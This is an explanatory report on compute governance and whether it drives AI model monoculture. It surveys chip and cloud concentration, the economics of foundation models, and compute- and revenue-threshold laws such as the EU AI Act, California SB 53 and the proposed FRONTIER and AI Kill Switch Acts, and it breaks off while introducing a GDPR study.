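# Compute governance and foundation-model monoculture

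## What are compute governance and model monoculture, and how could one cause the other?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or compute, that AI systems need. Governments do this by controlling, or collecting information about, specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the cloud companies that rent them out. Model monoculture is the reliance of many institutions, such as hospitals, banks, employers and public offices, on the same AI model or on models that share major parts. Compute governance could unintentionally cause model monoculture by leaving fewer companies able to build or host AI models. The institutions that depend on those companies may then fail on the same cases or at the same time.

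### How developers build and run AI models

Most current AI models are neural networks, which use very large sets of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To train a model, the developer's computers run huge quantities of text, images or other data through the network and adjust the weights until the outputs improve. Engineers measure this work, called training compute, in arithmetic operations, and the total rises with the number of weights and the amount of data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, estimates that training compute for notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling roughly every six months.

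Inference is the use of a model after training. Producing one answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular service has millions of users. By early 2024, inference already took up most AI compute.

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other companies use to build many different applications. The developer pays for the expensive training once. A firm that wants a résumé screener or a customer-service chatbot then adapts the finished model, often by fine-tuning it, which means briefly training it further on the firm's own examples. This saves a lot of money, but a flaw in the original model can spread to every product built on it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised the possibility of uniform failures across such adapted models, but added that homogenization "is not inevitable".

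Most developers rent chips from a cloud company, which keeps the hardware in its own data centre and lets customers use it over a network. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, known as hyperscalers, hold about two thirds of the world cloud market, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026). Sastry and colleagues found that in 2024 most major developers of large models either belonged to a hyperscaler or had a compute partnership with one. A hospital that uses an AI model may therefore depend on both the company that trained the model and the company whose data centre runs it.

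### Why regulators reach for compute

AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and governments could in principle regulate any of these. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is highly concentrated. They rate compute high on all four properties and none of the other three inputs high on any of them.

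Compute is detectable because large-scale AI uses a lot of space and electricity. At the time of the paper, a leading AI supercomputer had tens of thousands of chips, drew dozens of megawatts and filled a building the size of several football fields, which needed permits and a power supply. A satellite photograph can reveal a data centre but not which model, if any, is being trained there, and most large data centres also do work unrelated to AI.

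Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, ultimately by unplugging it. A chip that is busy with one customer's job is also unavailable to other customers. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips, look up the speed, memory and bandwidth of each type, and use those figures to estimate how large a training run a cluster could support. Nobody has a comparable measure for the talent of a research team.

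Concentration refers to how few companies can make the hardware. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Nvidia dominates chip design, and the hyperscalers dominate rental. Each of these is a chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers that whoever controls it controls the later stages of the supply chain. Sastry and colleagues say that concentration strengthens the other three properties. For example, a government that wants to know where the chips are can ask a handful of sellers instead of tracing thousands of buyers.

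Chips are bulky, power-hungry and countable however many companies own them, but rules can change how concentrated the market is. A government whose oversight works because there are few companies to watch has some reason to tolerate that concentration, and competition policy that succeeded in bringing in new suppliers would make its oversight harder. The paper lists the centralisation of power among the risks of compute governance, along with the chance that large companies will influence the regulator to serve their own interests. It also points out that a well-meant subsidy can centralise power, since buying researchers credits with existing cloud companies can reinforce the position of the largest ones. Apart from compute, only finished AI models receive a high rating in the paper, for the concentration of their supply.

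### The four levers

Governments have four main ways of acting on compute.

- A training-compute threshold is a number of operations above which a model or its developer falls under extra legal duties. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- A licence is a permission that a developer must obtain before it trains or releases an advanced model, or before it uses a large amount of compute.
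- An export authorisation is a permission to send advanced chips to a particular country or customer. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China in this way since October 2022.
- Duties on cloud companies require them to check who their customers are, to keep records and to report very large computing jobs. Some proposals would also have them cut off customers who break the rules.

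In the United States, licensing exists only in bills. One, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would require every company building advanced AI to hold a federal charter and win approval before each public release, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a presidential order of June 2026 instead set up voluntary government testing and stated that it authorises no mandatory licensing. A threshold can also use money instead of operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would cover systems whose training costs more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A system offered to others would be covered only if it had also earned its operator at least $500 million in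 the previous year.

Export control law now extends to rented chips. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule on remote access to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides computing power above a set limit to a company with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. BIS also expects the seller to obtain records of the data centre's customer checks, so the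 rule combines an export licence with duties on cloud companies.

The same rule shows how a regulation can grant a privilege. It adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, provided the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company and a Malaysian one could order identical chips for neighbouring sites in Malaysia, and only the Malaysian company's order would need a licence. BIS gives the risk of diversion to China as its reason, which may well be sound.

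### Three meanings of "monoculture"

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the crop across a whole region planted with one variety. Writers on AI use the word for at least three different things.

Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "digital monoculture" for an industry in which a few developers make nearly identical products with similar weaknesses. Corrigan emphasizes the small number of companies, while computer scientists start from the users. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) defined algorithmic monoculture as a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the definition to include systems that only share components, such as training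 data. They feared this would lead to what they called outcome homogenization, in which the same person gets a bad result from every institution he or she deals with.

Few providers, shared components and identical outcomes can each occur without the other two. Imagine a city in which forty employers screen résumés.

Two software vendors could serve all forty employers but train a separate model for each from scratch, using only that employer's hiring records. The city would have few providers, but the employers would share no model, and an applicant rejected by one would have a fair chance at the next. Alternatively, forty competing vendors could each adapt the same open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published for anyone to run) to a client with its own idea of a good candidate. There would be many providers and a shared component, but the decisions could still differ.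 Even without software, forty hiring managers with the same prejudice would turn down the same people. Bommasani and colleagues also observe that managers often agreed on whom to reject long before algorithms arrived.

Their experiments also show that sharing components does not always lead systems to fail the same people. When separate systems learned from the same training data, failures were reliably concentrated on the same individuals. When the systems shared a foundation model, the results were mixed and depended on how the researchers had adapted it. Training only a small final layer on top of an unchanged model produced more uniform outcomes than fine-tuning did. The models, CLIP for images and RoBERTa for text, are old and small by current standards, so the results are better evidence that systems can share a model without failing the same people than of how often this happens today.

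A market with few sellers has high market concentration. Monoculture means that many institutions rely on the same model or on models that share major parts. Outcome homogenization means that the same people or cases get the same result, often the same wrong one, from many institutions. Much of the argument over compute rules concerns market concentration, and evidence about it does not by itself show monoculture or outcome homogenization.

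### The causal chain

The claim that compute governance leads to shared failure has five steps:

1. Compute rules raise the cost of building or hosting AI models, or grant privileges to some companies and not to others.
2. Fewer developers or hosts remain in the market.
3. Institutions come to rely on the same models.
4. Their errors and outages coincide.
5. The harm is greater than the same number of scattered failures would have done.

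Any of these links can fail, so each needs its own test, in that order.

Whether the costs of compliance drive companies out of the market depends heavily on the threshold at which the duties start. Legal staff and safety tests cost a small company a larger share of its income than a large one, which is why critics of licensing expect it to protect incumbents. A high enough threshold spares small companies altogether, and Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of regulation for this kind of reason. Corrigan also expects the AI industry to become less competitive, but he attributes this to the organisation of the supply chain, the economics of development and the industry's belief that bigger models are better, and does not list compute rules as a cause. If he is right, much of the narrowing would happen without compute rules, and only the rest should be attributed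 to them.

Export controls might even add chip suppliers. Sastry and colleagues report the concern that American restrictions are speeding up China's effort to build its own chip industry, and the counterargument that this effort began long before 2022. A second supply chain would mean more chipmakers worldwide, even if buyers in any one country could not choose freely among them.

A market with few companies can still have many models, because one provider can sell several. An institution can also use more than one provider at once, which economists call multi-homing. Even when there are many providers, users can settle on a single popular open-weight model.

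The fourth step groups errors and outages together, but they have different causes. Two rival models in the same data centre will both go down in a power failure, though they may seldom make the same mistake. A single open-weight model on twenty independent hosts will repeat its mistakes on all of them, but if one host fails, the other nineteen keep running. A rule that reduces the number of cloud companies therefore raises the risk of shared outages, while one that reduces the number of developers raises the risk of shared errors.

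Shared failures can be worth accepting if they are rare enough, even if they are worse than scattered ones. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) cites a simplified model of financial firms in which outsourcing to the cloud makes the whole system more resilient only if the cloud companies are significantly more resilient than the individual firms. This condition is demanding, but a large, well-run provider might meet it.

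Supporters of compute governance also claim that a few large providers are easier to oversee than many small ones. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) presents cloud companies as intermediaries between the state and AI developers. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the four jobs they could do in that role are securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules.

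## How concentrated is AI today, and how much of that is due to economics alone?

A few companies dominate most layers of the AI industry. The costs of building AI models would favour large companies even without compute rules, so those rules can account for only part of the concentration.

### Chips and data centres

Nvidia's chips account for more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and chips designed by Google and Amazon account for most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of estimates by the research group Epoch AI. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a working paper on the economics of AI, cites an estimate by the bank Wells Fargo that in early 2024 Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip it sells. That market excludes Google's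 in-house chips, which are a different kind called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The difference between 98% and 60% may therefore come entirely from what each estimate counts, so it is poor evidence that Nvidia's share has fallen.

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting each into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, based on peak speed. Epoch is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia, which are based on the company's reported revenue, and least confident in those for Amazon.

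There are few big buyers, too. Between 2024 and 2026, Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its newsletter gives slightly lower figures, about two thirds and 60%, so the share is uncertain by a few points, but it rises in both. Google owns the most, about a quarter of the world total according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and most of its capacity is its own TPUs.

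Three of the best-known model developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, according to a tentative estimate from Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, including Google, which also competes with them through its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Counting model developers overstates the number of independent suppliers, because several of them depend on the same few cloud companies.

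### Models and their users

At the end of 2023, OpenAI's own products accounted for 39% of spending on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and Microsoft's for another 30%, according to IoT Analytics market research that Korinek and Vipra cite. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, so 69% of spending went to products that used a single family of models. Google DeepMind had 7%. Meta's open-weight Llama models had no share, however many people used them, because they earned no revenue. The whole market was worth only about $3 billion, and shares in such a young market can change quickly.

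By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard. OpenAI was still well ahead in users and revenue, which shows that a company can keep its customers after losing its technical lead.

Regulators have measured the concentration of AI suppliers to businesses in some detail for one sector, UK finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms. The survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, and three quarters of them already used AI. The three most common outside suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers.

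These are shares of reported providers and may differ considerably from shares of spending or of decisions made. Foundation models accounted for only 17% of the firms' AI uses, so the 44% also covers suppliers of older and more specialised models. Outside suppliers delivered a third of all uses, up from 17% in the 2022 survey. British finance in 2024 relied more heavily on the same clouds than on the same models, which suggests that shared outages are the more immediate danger there.

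### Why the market favours a few companies

Korinek and Vipra argue that AI is concentrated because training a model is expensive, while adapting it and answering each additional question are cheap. They cite an estimate that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, excluding trial runs.

Average cost per customer falls as a developer gains customers. If F is the fixed cost, n the number of customers and c the cost of serving each one, the average cost is F/n + c. Suppose a model costs $130 million to train and $20 a year per customer to run. A developer with one million customers has to collect $150 from each to break even in the first year, while one with a hundred million needs only $21.30. The smaller developer could not match that price without losing money, even if it were just as efficient. The same model can also draft letters, check code and plan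 holidays, so a developer can spread the training cost over many markets.

The fixed cost is also rising, as spending on compute for leading models has roughly tripled each year. When the cost of entry rises, a market of a given size supports fewer companies. Suppose customers pay AI developers $12 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and a competitive model costs $1 billion a year to develop. At most twelve developers can cover their costs. If development costs then triple while this surplus doubles, the limit falls to eight. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether development costs or revenue will grow faster, and their conclusion depends on this. If revenue keeps pace with training costs, the number of viable developers need not fall.

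Scarce inputs make entry harder still. A newcomer needs chips from a supply chain with several near-monopolists. It needs data, which large platforms own and websites increasingly withhold. In one count that the paper cites, 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. It also needs researchers, who are harder to hire without enough chips because they prefer employers with plenty of compute.

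Large technology companies can ease these shortages by joining with model developers, which economists call vertical integration. Google designs its own chips, trains models on them and puts the models into Gmail. Microsoft invested close to $14 billion in OpenAI and for a time was its only cloud provider. Such arrangements can lower prices because one company adds a single profit margin instead of two companies each adding one. They also let a cloud company disadvantage a developer that competes with its own models. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suggest that rising investment requirements played an important part in these takeovers.

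None of this stops the survivors from competing hard. Once a model exists, its developer gains from any price above the small cost of running it, so rivals with similar products undercut one another until the price is close to that cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition. The products were certainly similar in late 2024. On the leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra use, people compare two models' answers to the same request, and the chance that model A wins is

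P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)),

where Δ is A's lead in points. OpenAI's top model led Google's by 37 points, which gave it about a 55% chance of winning, hardly better than a coin toss. OpenAI had by then cut the price of producing a given amount of text by 92% in less than twenty months.

Prices that low may never repay the cost of training. Developers accept the losses because they hope to be among the few left when others give up, as happened with search engines and social networks. Korinek and Vipra call this danger "market tipping". Some of the forces that tipped earlier markets are weaker in AI. A chatbot becomes little more useful to someone when a friend joins the same service, and user data is not the main source of better models. But AI also has a tipping force of its own, because a developer with the best model can use it to build the next one faster and so pull further ahead.

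### Who has led since 2024

Leads have become much shorter, whereas we would expect them to get longer if they reinforced themselves in this way. Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model has the highest. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days. From February 2024 to June 2026, seventeen more models took first place, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days.

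The seventeen new leaders are individual models, and companies often overtook their own. A slightly later table from Epoch AI, which lists the developer of each record-setting model, also gives seventeen between February 2024 and June 2026: twelve from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google DeepMind. The lead passed from one company to another nine times. That count is slightly uncertain, because the last change, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, rests on less than one point and disappears in Epoch's other edition of the scores. Epoch AI also finds that every leading model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

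The best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day in that period, Epoch took the strongest open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the overall leader was not clearly better. This test was generous, since the open model only had to win in 5% of simulated re-scorings. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. An earlier analysis found an average lag of three months for 2023 to 2025, so open developers have kept up fairly well without closing the gap.

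Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased. These unreleased models also weaken the evidence against a self-reinforcing lead, since a company could be pulling ahead internally while the lead among public models keeps changing.

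On the whole, the record up to mid-2026 supports Korinek and Vipra's account of fierce competition among a few leaders, with little sign that the technical race has tipped to one of them. It does not show whether sales have tipped, because a capability index does not measure who buys what.

### How a contested market can have few sellers

A market is contested if its leading companies could lose their position to rivals or newcomers. Contested markets often have many sellers, but they can also have few. For example, three AI developers could each hold a third of the market and take turns having the best model. Their customers would get falling prices and steadily improving models, but would still have only three companies to choose from.

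Newcomers can reach the top group if they have enough money. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model ranked third on the leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the market is contestable "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". Only billionaires and the largest technology companies can spend that much. The threat of their entry may hold prices down even if the market never has many suppliers.

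Open-weight models also widen the choice. A hospital that can manage with a model as good as last winter's best can download one and run it on hardware it chooses, which limits what closed developers can charge for all but their newest models. The hospital still needs chips, though, and will probably rent them from one of the same cloud companies.

The risk of shared failures depends more on how many models are in use at one time than on how often the leading model changes. If every bank switched to the new leading model every seven weeks, the monoculture would still be complete, because all of them would be using the same model at any one time. In practice, many customers switch slowly and some use several models, so changes in the lead probably bring some variety, but Epoch's rankings do not measure it.

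### What compute rules could have added

Much of the concentration in models is older than the rules that critics blame for it, so compliance with those rules cannot explain OpenAI's early lead. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months before Executive Order 14110, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the order's reporting threshold. Korinek and Vipra described a market dominated by OpenAI in September 2023, also before the order. The 69% share at the end of 2023 came after the order but before the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which places duties on general-purpose models above a compute threshold.

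The American controls on chip exports to China are harder to rule out as a cause of concentration, because they began shortly before ChatGPT appeared. They could not have kept European or American start-ups out of the market, but they could have held back Chinese developers, so regulation may explain part of the American monopoly on leading models. Epoch's comparison of the two countries starts in 2023, after the controls took effect, so it doesn't show how large the gap was before them.

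The five largest owners' share of compute rose from 63% to 71% while new rules came into force, but this rise is also hard to attribute to the rules because soaring costs would have produced one too. Epoch AI also judged its figures from before 2024 too unstable to use. Other government measures pushed against concentration. The United States committed more than $50 billion to domestic chip research and manufacturing, and the European Union committed €43 billion. Korinek and Vipra add that the AI Act's transparency duties may help small companies understand and challenge established models, which would offset some of the Act's paperwork burden.

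Laws that apply above a set amount of training compute would provide better evidence. Training costs rise gradually with model size, so economics alone should reduce the number of developers gradually. If a legal threshold deters developers, there should be many models just below it and few just above it, and this pattern should appear only after the law takes effect. Checking this requires knowing how much compute each model used, which developers increasingly don't disclose. Epoch AI's table has no training-compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

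Export rules apply to some countries and not others, which allows another comparison. Suppose locally owned cloud companies' share of new AI chips falls from 40% to 25% in countries where a new licence requirement applies, and from 40% to 35% in similar countries where it does not. Five points of the first fall would have happened anyway, and the rule would account for the other ten. This only works if the share was following the same trend in both groups before the rule, so researchers would need several years of data on chip purchases, broken down by country and by the location of the buyer's headquarters. They would also have to check whether local companies moved their orders to the unaffected countries, because that would keep the share there higher than it would otherwise have been, and the comparison would exaggerate the harm.

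## Do compute thresholds and licences keep smaller developers out?

Laws that use training-compute thresholds mostly require developers to report on their largest models, and rarely require them to get permission before release. A developer that must report publishes or files documents about a model and releases it on its own schedule, though the regulator can fine it later if the documents are false or missing. If the law requires a licence, the developer must wait until an official approves the model. Both reporting and licensing cost money, but licensing also delays the release and the licence may be refused, so licensing could do much more to keep small developers out.

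### What the rules require

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | Permission before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations | No |
| California SB 53 | Law | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Same tests as California | No |
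| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Developers above 10^26 operations, with two higher tiers for revenue and AI spending | No, but officials could suspend a model in an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Companies that offer a system with over $100 million of compute behind it and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | No, but officials could order a shutdown after an incident |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders–Casar) | Bill | Developers of "advanced" AI | Yes, after a pause |

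The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025.

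A rough calculation shows how much money the thresholds represent. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, that training achieves 40% of this speed, and that the chip rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

which cost about $140 million. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

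California and New York share a two-tier design. In the lower tier, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, every developer above 10^26 operations must publish a report before releasing a new model, covering, for example, its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. New York originally defined its upper tier by compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois has a closely related law, SB 315, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office groups with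 these two.

Companies that host or adapt other developers' models mostly fall outside these rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model is not a frontier developer in New York. California's statute, in the copy published by CounselStack, counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Without that requirement, a start-up that lightly fine-tuned a very large open-weight model could qualify, because California adds the compute used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run. The European Commission's guidelines similarly treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if it adds more than a third of the original training compute.

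The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would add federal duties in three tiers. Any developer above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government within 72 hours of a critical safety incident, such as the theft of its weights. A "large" developer, one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, would also have to publish a risk framework, register and undergo an independent audit each year. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would have to retain a verification organisation that reports on it at least every six months. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on a discussion forum, puts about five companies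 in this top tier.

The bill's licences are for the verification organisations. Registration comes closer to a licence for developers, since a large developer could not build or operate a frontier model without a current filing and a paid fee. But the filing covers only details such as the company's address, owners and contact people, and officials could not use it to reject a model for what it can do. They could act against a model only in an emergency, by suspending it for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one.

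The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop a system, cut off its users and shut it down. Its definition of a covered company includes those that operate a system they did not train. A cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting another developer's model could fall under the bill, but New York's rules would not cover it.

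Only the Sanders–Casar bill would clearly create a licence for models. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and only then would approvals begin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. How many companies this affects depends on the threshold for "advanced". A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover any model with more than half of GPT-4's training compute, while 10^26 would exclude GPT-4 and everything smaller. An older Senate bill, S. 2938, uses the higher figure and would require Department of Energy testing for models above it, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

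All of these bills are far from certain to pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to push for rules on frontier models but warns that divided government makes their content and timing uncertain.

### How much does compliance cost?

Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs every covered developer $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. If both would otherwise have a 10% profit margin, the smaller developer loses 20% of its profit and the larger one loses 0.2%.

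However, revenue is a poor measure of what a start-up can afford when it lives on investors' money. A developer that only just enters the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier has averaged about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million a year in AI spending over three years. The same $10 million would take 60% of its revenue but add only 3% to its spending. Investors who have agreed to put a billion dollars into training models are unlikely to give up over another 3%.

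Official estimates suggest that reporting alone costs far less than $10 million. In 2024 BIS proposed quarterly reports from developers of models above 10^26 operations and from owners of very large computing clusters. It expected at most fifteen companies to have to report and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. For fifteen companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work. The proposal lapsed along with Executive Order 14110, so nobody could compare the estimate with what companies spent.

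*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a new quality-management system under the EU AI Act would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. These estimates cover "high-risk" applications, such as hiring software, not foundation models. They also exclude the audits and continuous outside assessment in the FRONTIER Act, which would probably cost much more than the paperwork. But even a hypothetical compliance cost of $10 million would be only 7% of the $140 million needed for a single training run at the American threshold, and the developer must also pay for researchers and failed experiments.

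Overlapping laws can multiply compliance costs. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, leaving them one set of rules to follow. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's outline of November 19 would instead keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Trahan had not published a revised bill text by late November, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If they were adopted, companies that operate across the country would have to follow the federal rules and any stricter state ones. A single risk framework might satisfy all of them at little extra cost,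 but conflicting definitions or audit schedules would most burden companies with few lawyers.

### What happens at the threshold

A developer whose planned training run is just above a compute threshold can get below it with little loss in performance. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a language model's prediction error is inversely proportional to roughly the 0.05 power of training compute, if nothing else limits it. Using 10% less compute therefore raises the error by only about 0.5%. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could trim it to just under 10^26 and hardly notice the difference.

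A model trained just below the threshold would have an error about 12% higher than models trained with ten times the threshold compute. That difference is enough to matter to customers, so a developer that wants to compete with those larger models will probably pay for compliance. A compute threshold may therefore produce a cluster of models just below it without preventing anyone from challenging the leaders.

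A revenue threshold is harder to avoid without turning customers away. A developer that makes a 10% profit and owes an extra $10 million a year once it reaches $500 million in revenue would need another $100 million in revenue to recover the cost. A stagnant company might prefer to stay below the threshold, but a fast-growing one could go from $500 million to $600 million in a few months.

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act count the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under the same control. A small developer bought by a technology giant therefore enters the upper tier at once, but the giant already employs people who handle such duties. If the developer reached the threshold alone, it would have to hire them itself. This makes selling the company slightly more attractive, though training costs are a much stronger reason to sell.

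Fixed compute thresholds also catch more companies as chips improve. JD Supra cites a projection of around 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If computing became five times cheaper, the $140 million run would cost $28 million, and the threshold would cover developers that legislators did not have in mind when they wrote the law. California requires an annual review of its definitions. The FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years and would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Kill Switch Act avoids much of the problem because it sets its threshold at $100 million of compute at current cloud prices, which buys more operations as prices fall.

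Revenue tests can also exempt developers that a safety regulator would want covered. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act relied on revenue alone, so a laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue could have trained frontier models without any duties under the act. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions before it had a product. The bill closed the loophole by setting no minimum revenue for its lowest tier. This is a real drawback for competition, since well-funded newcomers without revenue are among the few companies that could challenge the leaders. But the lowest tier's duties are light, and a newcomer would need the annual audit only once its revenue passed $50 million over three years.

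### Open-weight releases

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over the model, which makes some duties harder to fulfil. The EU AI Act excuses developers of open-source models from some of its paperwork, but not if the model poses systemic risk. If training takes more than 10^25 operations, an open-weight developer may owe the same testing and incident reporting as a closed one, even though it can see much less of what users do with the model.

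Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing a model's weights counts as a substantial modification of the model. A company that had already sold access to a model over the internet would have to publish another report, including any new assessment of catastrophic risk, before or when it let people download the weights. This adds work, but the developer still decides whether to release the weights. Under a suspension order, the developer could stop distributing the weights but could not recall copies on other people's computers.

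The Kill Switch Act raises the same difficulty more sharply, because a company can stop a model on its own servers but not the copies that customers have downloaded. The bill covers only companies that offer a system through a hosted service or a similar mechanism, and it exempts academic and non-commercial use. A laboratory that only gives its weights away would probably not be covered. For a large company that both hosts a model and releases its weights, it is unclear whether the duty to shut down a system extends to downloaded copies. If officials decided that it did, the company would have good reason to stop publishing its weights. The bill does require officials to consider how developers make weights available when updating its definitions.

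Fewer open releases would hurt competition more than one would expect from the number of developers affected. One published model can support dozens of independent hosts and hundreds of adapted versions, none of which would exist if the developer kept the model closed. A duty that costs a large open-weight developer little could therefore leave companies too small for the law to cover with fewer choices.

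### What happened to web vendors after the GDPR

Thresholds for AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on the number of developers. The nearest measured case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that authorities began to enforce in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied its effect on vendors that supply websites with tools for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. They looked at more than 27,000 popular websites before and after enforcement began and recorded which vendors each one used.

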